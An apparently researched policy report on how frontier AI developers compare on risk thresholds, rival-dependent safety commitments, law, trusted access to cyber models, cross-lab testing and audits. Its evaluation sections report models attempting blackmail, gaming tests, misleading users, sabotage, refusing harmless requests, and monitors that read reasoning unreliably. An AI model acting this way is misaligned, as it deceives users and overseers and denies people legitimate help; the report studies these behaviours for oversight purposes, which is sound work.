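The policies agree most closely on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lower threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns meaningful help to people with a basic technical background. Google asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model that crossed one company's lower threshold would probably cross the others' or come close.

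Beyond biology and chemistry, the companies do not list all the same dangers. Google has a threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, choosing to handle it through its rules for using its products. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, while Google's thresholds still cover them.

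The policies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google has one, for a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. The company clearly takes the risk seriously, since it held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, but it has not published when it would do so again.

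All three companies have a threshold for AI that can take over AI research. They fear that progress would then become too fast for the people in charge to notice and respond to new dangers. The table compares the highest threshold each company sets for this risk.

| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
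| **Required safeguard** | Public goals for security, record-keeping and alignment tests, plus a published risk report | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Very strong security recommended, and a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| **Outside review** | At least one independent reviewer, guaranteed only if the public report omits important information | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and they are feasible | Outside experts as needed |
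| **If a rival proceeds without safeguards** | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead | May reduce its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | May accept security that only matches the rival's |

The thresholds are similar, but their numbers differ. Anthropic's figure is a doubled pace, which it defines as two years' progress in one. If models normally became nine times more capable in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, a doubled pace would make them 81 times more capable (9 × 9). OpenAI's figure is five times the speed of 2024. A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's, even if the two companies agreed on every measurement. Google gives no figure. It has a separate, lower level for AI progress that is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves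 more to judgment.

The policies differ more in what they require once a model crosses the threshold. Of the three, only OpenAI's requires an immediate halt in development. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or puts it to risky internal use, but not before it trains the model further. Anthropic calls its goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on them publicly.

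A company can also redraw a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in both April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and admits that this has been difficult to define. That reason is sensible enough, but Anthropic is the company closest to the threshold and chose the definition itself.

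This had happened before, in May 2025, when Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. It began applying that level later the same month. It argued that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that very few employees could steal one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

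Under a rule from April 2025, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

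Google's policy has a similar provision. When Google decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe to release, it may consider which similar models are already available and how well their makers protect them. The reasoning is that one more source of help adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Google also says its recommended security levels are effective only if the whole field adopts them.

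Anthropic made the largest change because it had promised the most. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The rewrite of February 24, 2026 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The list of measures for the industry was demanding, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following them alone.

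Anthropic's explanation was again the collective action problem. Anthropic added that a careful company that stopped alone would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models, which might leave the world less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments for three situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though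 not necessarily by delaying.

A company in an assurance game would behave much like this. The commitments don't cover the situation where the original policy was most useful, when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. Even the commitment to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about all of them, and the results for the White House commitments suggest such evidence is scarce.

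Critics regard the new policy as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed it among decisions he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation, because it abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices in favor of safety, such as strict filtering of biological requests, the delay of Mythos and support for California's safety law, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they do not replace a rule that other people could rely on in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

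The companies are right that one company halting alone might achieve little. Dropping a promise a company doesn't expect to keep also has some merit, since governments and competitors could be misled into relying on it. Anthropic must now say publicly when it considers its models' risks high in absolute terms. If it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve.

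Each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careless, and each has a financial incentive to decide that they are. One company's use of its clause can also make it easier for another to use its own. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, but not much stronger, and Google may count both companies' products when it assesses how much danger its own would add. A single developer with weak safeguards, even one that signed nothing, could give several others a reason to lower theirs. The Seoul promise had no exception for this. A company that released a model above its original threshold because a rival had done so would struggle to claim that it had kept its promise.

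### What the law requires

Governments have since turned parts of these policies into legal duties, which no longer depend on what competitors do. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. Those that don't sign it must show by other means that they meet the same obligations.

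Under the code, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a provider must have a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It should define risk levels based on measurable capabilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when the company's models might pass that level. Providers have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

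California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on frameworks and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a fine is small for companies of this size, though a public finding that one had broken the law might hurt it more.

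SB 53's main advance on the Seoul commitments is the duty to follow a published framework, so a company that breaks its own promise in California may now be breaking the law. But the company still writes the framework, and SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards without setting how strict they must be. As a result, a cautious developer takes on a heavier legal burden than a vague one.

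Perhaps for that reason, companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published one in May 2026 and said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents. Calvin criticized Anthropic for being the first to do so, and described its compliance framework as weaker than its main policy, with nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. If the legal duty applies only to the compliance document, the more ambitious policy is still voluntary, as it was in 2023.

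The law has nevertheless produced some agreement that the companies had not reached among themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, has risk levels for exactly the four dangers in the European code. One of them is harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own policy a year earlier.

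## Have they agreed on who may use their most capable models?

The leading developers have no common rule on who may use their most capable models. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reserved some of their models' most dangerous functions for vetted users, a practice known as trusted access, but each company chose its own criteria. The US government has added a voluntary review before release, on terms it has not published. Neither arrangement covers models that anyone can download, and Chinese developers keep releasing such models with capabilities close to those of the best American ones.

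### What a developer can choose

A developer with a new model has five main options, which it can combine.

| Who gets the model | Revenue | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone, as a download (open weights)** | Little direct income, because others can run the model without paying | None after release: users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back |
| **Any customer, through an online service (general release)** | The largest market | The developer can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts |
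| **Vetted users only (trusted access)** | A smaller market, and the expense of vetting | The developer knows its users but relies on them to protect their accounts |
| **The government, before anyone else** | Sales start later | Officials may influence when and to whom the developer releases the model |
| **The developer's own staff (internal use)** | None directly, though the model may speed up the company's research | No customer can misuse it, but outsiders can see little of what the company does with it |

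Developers increasingly release one model on two sets of terms. In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of vetted users as Mythos 5. This let the company sell the model widely without giving everyone access to the model's full hacking capabilities.

Anthropic first released Fable, the public version, with a very broad biology filter that also blocked harmless work, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which it said had "real costs" with customers. For most work, though, the safeguards now make little difference. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the current restricted model scores 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the public version, Fable 5.2, scores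 74.6%.

Trusted access also brings in money. OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic priced Mythos Preview, its first restricted model, at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that a user sends and $125 per million that the model writes. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. A company that restricts a model may therefore give up less income than it seems to.

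### Who may use their hacking skills

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different ways of choosing users. In April, Anthropic picked the organizations that could use Mythos Preview. A week later, OpenAI offered a cyber model to verified defenders, and one of its representatives told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI said it would use objective criteria and identity checks so that legitimate defenders of any size could qualify.

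OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how its program worked in May. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, approved defenders met fewer refusals, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Asked for a program that exploited the flaw, the ordinary model refused, while the version for approved defenders wrote a demonstration. That version refused to run the attack on a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

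In practice, the most important decision is who gets access to the top level. In August, OpenAI tested its next set of models on requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The top-level model responded to 95% of them, the version for the level below to 2% and the public version to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approval at the lower level therefore gave users almost no more help with this kind of work than the public version did.

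The two companies have since moved towards each other. In September, OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber functions to only a few testers, including the US government and some companies that protect critical infrastructure, though it declined to name the companies. This was close to the approach it had criticized in April. Anthropic moved in the other direction in October, when it expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* from one level of access to three, for which security professionals can apply.

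Google started later, in July, when it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On September 2 it opened the Fairwind Program for a newer version, with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* by Google's head of security, Flynn (2026).

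Google investigates the security history and ethical record of applicants to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Its conditions are stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because it admits only applicants' internal security teams and bars partners from sharing or selling access. OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into products and services for their own customers. This extends the benefit to organizations too small to apply, but probably leaves OpenAI knowing less about who ultimately uses its models.

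Each company also decides alone what the public may do with its models. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has allowed anyone to use its public model to find software flaws, but not to write programs that exploit them.

### Who may use their biology skills

Access to models' biology skills is less developed. Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional researchers could not yet use it for drug development, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Vetted scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a program Anthropic worked on with the US government.

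OpenAI reportedly has a biodefense program called GPT-Rosalind with its own vetting criteria, though Tech Jacks Solutions could not confirm the details. Google's Fairwind Program covers only cybersecurity.

This is surprising at first, because the companies' risk policies describe dangerous biological capabilities in very similar terms. A likely explanation is that early access has a more obvious benefit in cybersecurity. A software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it, sometimes within days. A laboratory that learns of a possible new pathogen has no comparably quick fix, so developers have less reason to rush the model to thousands of defenders.

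### Parallel policy, not a common rule

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the developers as "converging" on selective access. All three leading companies now check applicants, require them to meet security standards and give vetted users functions unavailable to the public. But these policies are parallel rather than joint, since the published descriptions of the programs mention no shared criteria, no common list of rejected applicants and no recognition of another company's approvals.

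The Frontier Model Forum has not set common rules for access. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reported an emerging consensus that two capabilities are especially dangerous: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. On access, it only listed possible measures, which it called "not prescriptive". It also explained that vetting is difficult because applicants can fabricate credentials or change employers, legitimate organizations can employ criminals, and checking people by hand is slow. None of the papers on the Forum's publication list through September is mainly about vetting.

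The companies face the same problem at about the same time and serve many of the same customers, which explains the similarity more simply than a hidden agreement would. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, were launch partners for Mythos Preview and also belong to OpenAI's program.

Separate programs give an impostor several chances. Suppose each of three companies wrongly approves 1% of malicious applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A malicious applicant who tries all three has about a 3% chance of being approved by at least one (1 − 0.99³). Sharing the names of rejected applicants would reduce that chance, but it would also make wrongful rejections more harmful. A small hospital that failed one company's checks for lack of paperwork could lose access to every leading model.

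Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that public rules should replace these private decisions. The rules would cover who is eligible, what users must do in return, who gets access first, who coordinates the process and what happens to those who misuse their access. They cite as a precedent coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw gives the maker time to fix it before making it public. That practice began informally and later became an international standard.

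Comcast's best argument is that no AI developer knows all the systems a country depends on, so a developer's own list is likely to miss some. Private selection also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. Comcast runs a large communications network and would probably benefit from the rules it proposes, but both points apply to any industry. In April, Anthropic itself invited other AI companies to help set standards for this work.

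### Government access before release

The closest thing to a common procedure came from the US government. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers.

Under the order, agencies run classified tests of a model's hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer than those partners. An unsigned draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order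 says it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

On August 4, officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Rivals thus accepted the same procedure, although each can still decide whether to submit a particular model.

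The White House has no plans to publish the framework, so what is known about it comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, record who used it and limit its own employees' access.

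The limit on employees' use could set developers back the most, because they use their new models to help build the next ones. A company that volunteered might lose a month of that help while its competitors kept theirs. Officials reduced this problem by asking for models that are nearly ready for release, which leaves companies free to use earlier versions internally.

Smaller developers objected to the secrecy because a company that officials had not briefed could not tell whether its model qualified or what it would be agreeing to. Developers of open models did not know whether they could submit them. They also feared that customers would treat government review as a seal of approval and come to prefer closed models that had received it. Nolan reported a broader worry that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules for everyone.

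Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since the tests could show an adversary which attacks the government fears most. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. The order provides for classified tests but doesn't require officials to keep the rest secret.

It is also uncertain how voluntary the review is. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export-control powers to impose the ban that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) points out that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. That cooperation did not prevent the ban, but a developer that has seen officials use these powers still has a reason to volunteer, even if the order imposes no penalty for refusing.

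Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would prefer a law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous releases, with protections against political favoritism. Such a law would remove the advantage of staying out of an agreement, at least for American companies.

### The dispute over open weights

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them. Officials told companies in August that they were considering whether to include open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). As Nolan observed, the exemption covers the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

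The best argument for open weights is that defenders should not depend on a few companies' permission. A small organization can download an open model without passing anyone's checks, and can use it on confidential code without sending that code to a developer. No company or government can take away a copy running on the organization's own machines. By contrast, defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it along with everyone else when Anthropic withdrew it in June.

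But a developer that releases dangerous weights can never take them back. The Forum's February report notes that further training can undo a model's safety training, and a criminal who runs the model privately faces no monitoring. Defenders also need more time than attackers, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while the owner of a large network has to find many, repair them and test the repairs.

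Each argument seems right about different models. If a model adds little to the tools criminals already have, restricting it mostly hurts defenders. If it can find serious flaws that nobody can find without it, even a few months' delay may prevent a lot of damage. So the disagreement is partly about how long developers should wait before releasing the weights, and they have no agreed way to decide.

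They may not have to wait long for someone else to release a similar model. Nolan wrote in August that open models from the three Chinese developers kept coming "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

If one of those companies released its weights, a model with the skills that Anthropic withheld from the public in April could be available to download between December 2026 and June 2027. The prediction was about AI companies in general, though, so open models may take longer.

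The main obstacle to a common access rule is that developers outside the agreement can release the weights of similar models. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same applicants, a refused applicant could wait for such a release and download the weights. Ordinary customers who found the checks tiresome could do the same. The companies would pay for vetting and lose some sales, and the protection would last only until a competitor released a similar model.

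Bringing that competitor in would be difficult. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum's own members have different interests. Meta is developing open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A Forum rule against releasing the weights of such models would restrict Meta much more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell access to closed models.

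A temporary restriction can still be useful if defenders use the time well. Suppose an open equivalent appears six months after a closed model is ready. A full 30-day government review would leave trusted partners about five months to find and repair flaws before everyone else had the same tool. The benefit depends on how fast they can repair them, which Anthropic had identified as the bottleneck by June.

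## Do they test each other's models and share safety research?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models once, in the summer of 2025, and published the results. In 2026 they negotiated over a binding agreement to repeat the tests, but neither company appears to have announced one. Both the 2025 tests and the proposed agreement covered only models already on sale. Developers share safety research more freely, mostly by publishing it, which requires no agreement.

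### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies have since replaced all six models, so the findings are useful mainly for showing what such an exercise can uncover.

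The testers used the same public interface as paying customers, but each company relaxed some of the external filters that screen requests to its models and the models' answers. These filters are separate from the refusals a model learns in training, so relaxing them let the testers see how the model itself responded to harmful requests. Both companies wanted to know what a model would try to do if given the chance, not how much damage it could cause in practice.

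Anthropic's main tool was an auditing agent, a version of Claude that plays a user, invents a situation and tries to draw out bad behavior over a long conversation. Another copy of Claude scored the results. o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of these tests, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were also especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional. In separate scenarios built to tempt models into harmful acts, o3 tried blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to adapt the scenarios for these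 two models, so their figures are not comparable with Claude's.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to keep a password secret, and both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. In another, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and were most easily fooled when the disguised question asked how people had done something in the past.

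On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 answered far more often, so it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each to look for deception. One tested whether a model would claim to have finished an impossible programming job. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deception overall.

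### What each company learned

Neither company named a dangerous flaw in its models that its own tests had missed entirely. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched OpenAI's existing priorities, and that it had already found similar strengths in its own reasoning models. It most valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said it had gained new evidence about how well Claude follows instructions and withstands attacks, but did not identify any result that surprised it.

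In OpenAI's tests, the automatic grader marked some safe answers as failures, more often with Claude. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria to apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure because it wasn't a blunt refusal. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's own reasoning models on the disguised questions.

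Anthropic had a similar problem because it had built much of its test software around Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations, often by announcing an action and then not taking it. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its imperfect setup for running OpenAI's models.

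A company that tests only its own models is unlikely to notice when its tests fit those models too closely. Swapping models with another company can help reveal this, but the benefit is modest for the work involved. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organizing and requires experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the test materials would reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several of its own, including the sabotage test.

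### A commercial dispute at the same time

In August 2025, Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools. It alleged that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI would still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies published their joint results a few weeks later.

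So Anthropic tried to separate safety from competition by letting a rival examine Claude but not build products with it. This worked well enough for the companies to finish a project they had already started, but it would be harder to enforce over a longer period. A programmer who sends Claude a hundred difficult coding problems could be checking whether it cheats or studying a competitor's product, and the requests might look the same.

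The access was also voluntary, and either side could withdraw it. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked how the industry could set a standard for collaboration "despite the billions of dollars invested", as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. A binding contract might have solved part of this problem by preventing a company angry about one team's conduct from cutting off another team's safety tests.

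### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Researchers from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already made a joint request in a July 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of a plan to deceive. The paper described reading the chain of thought as a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI.

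They feared that further training could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language, or that training a model to write acceptable reasoning would teach it to hide the rest. Models with new designs might also reason without writing anything down. The paper asked developers to measure how well an overseer can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

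The joint evaluation showed that reading a model's reasoning can expose misbehaviour, but not reliably. Given an impossible programming task, o3 wrote openly that it could get round the requirement by adjusting the tests, but parts of its reasoning were close to gibberish ("vantage illusions circumvent walkway illusions"). Opus 4 was harder to catch because it often avoided words associated with lying, even when it then misled the user.

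OpenAI could read and publish Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic could not use any test that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Keeping a model's reasoning private protects it from distillation but also prevents rivals from checking it for deception.

OpenAI published a set of tests for this kind of monitoring in December 2025, which met part of the paper's request. But no published agreement between the developers appears to require them to keep reasoning readable, and the paper's recommendation could not bind the companies its authors worked for. Developers gave up fairly little by following it in 2025, when the leading models already reasoned mostly in words. They would give up more if a new design were more capable but overseers could not read its reasoning. A company that adopted such a design would break no known promise to its competitors.

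### Research that needs little trust

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund requires even less of the companies. The Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors announced it in October 2023, with more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop better ways of testing models. The companies share the expense and can all use the results, and none of them has to disclose anything to a rival. The sum is also too small to affect any company's competitive position.

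Researchers can often compare rival models without an agreement between the developers. In one project, participants in Anthropic's Fellows program worked with Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The researchers also found contradictions in the written rules that developers use to shape a model's behavior. A developer can correct these contradictions without learning its competitors' secrets.

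Independent firms now publish comparisons of current models too. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, measured how often models cheat by exploiting gaps in a test instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google and xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases, did not take part in the 2025 exchange. On this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most willing to test each other's models, may not be the ones that most need such testing.

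### The agreement that has not appeared

On September 21, 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that the two companies had come close to a formal arrangement. They and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of the report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, for weaknesses and dangerous behavior, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

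Accounts of what happened next differ. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* relayed that it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the agreement before OpenAI's 2026 security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeated a podcast's statement that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage "for unknown reasons".

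The podcast was summarizing other reporting, so it is weak evidence that the deal fell through. But neither company appears to have confirmed a signed agreement or published new joint results. A week before the report, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He didn't mention mutual testing. The talks most likely lapsed or stalled, and nobody has publicly established why.

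### Why unreleased models are harder to share

The proposed terms required about as little as a binding testing agreement could. Any customer can already question a commercial model, so a rival with the same access learns little that it couldn't learn as a paying customer. Ehsan suggests that fear of distillation was an obstacle. That risk seems small for a model already on sale, especially if the rival promises not to keep the data, but it would grow if the developer also removed its usual limits on the number or type of requests.

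A week before the report, Elon Musk made a much more ambitious proposal that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies let competitors test their models before release. The companies would then no longer rely solely on their own evaluations. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he acknowledged that his rivals had not accepted.

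Testing a model before release is more useful because the developer can still fix it or hold it back. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, they had already been in public use for some time. Anthropic took some comfort in this because it made further major surprises unlikely, but it also limited what the tests could achieve. However, testing before release would give a competitor advance knowledge of the model, which is the reason unreleased capabilities are so hard to share. A promise to delete data would not erase what the competitor had learned.

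The developers fear that even independent evaluators embedded with them could take secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A rival's own employees would be a greater risk. OpenAI has nevertheless agreed to give Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, access to some unreleased models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. An intermediary like Apollo, or possibly a shared body such as SAFA, could test a model without giving a competitor access to it.

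Testing methods can be as sensitive as the model itself. To find the worst a model can do, testers need effective ways to bring out its full abilities, and the same techniques may help a rival build a better product. A company that asks to check a competitor's model for a new kind of cyberattack may also reveal that its own model can already carry one out. Published tests avoid this problem, but developers can train their models to pass them, and such tests are unlikely to cover a danger that only one company has seen.

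Any warning from a rival would also create a written record. Musk argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a competitor had warned about it. He saw this as an advantage because it would make the warning hard to ignore. Ehsan sees it as a problem for voluntary testing, because a company can avoid the record by not taking part. He thinks only a rule that applies to every developer would remove the incentive to stay out. His argument is plausible, but there is no evidence that this incentive is why OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign.

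## Can they agree on outside audits and common standards?

Six companies have agreed to let outsiders audit their safety controls and promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They have not agreed on what an auditor should test or what counts as passing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to settle these questions through SAFA, the joint body they are planning but don't appear to have launched yet. Meta agreed to the audits but opposes industry-wide coordination on safety.

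### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it mainly sells the chips the others use to train their models. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The one-page commitments describe four layers of control. On December 3, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for each layer (CNA, 2026).

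| Layer | What each company should have | What is due, and when |
|---|---|---|
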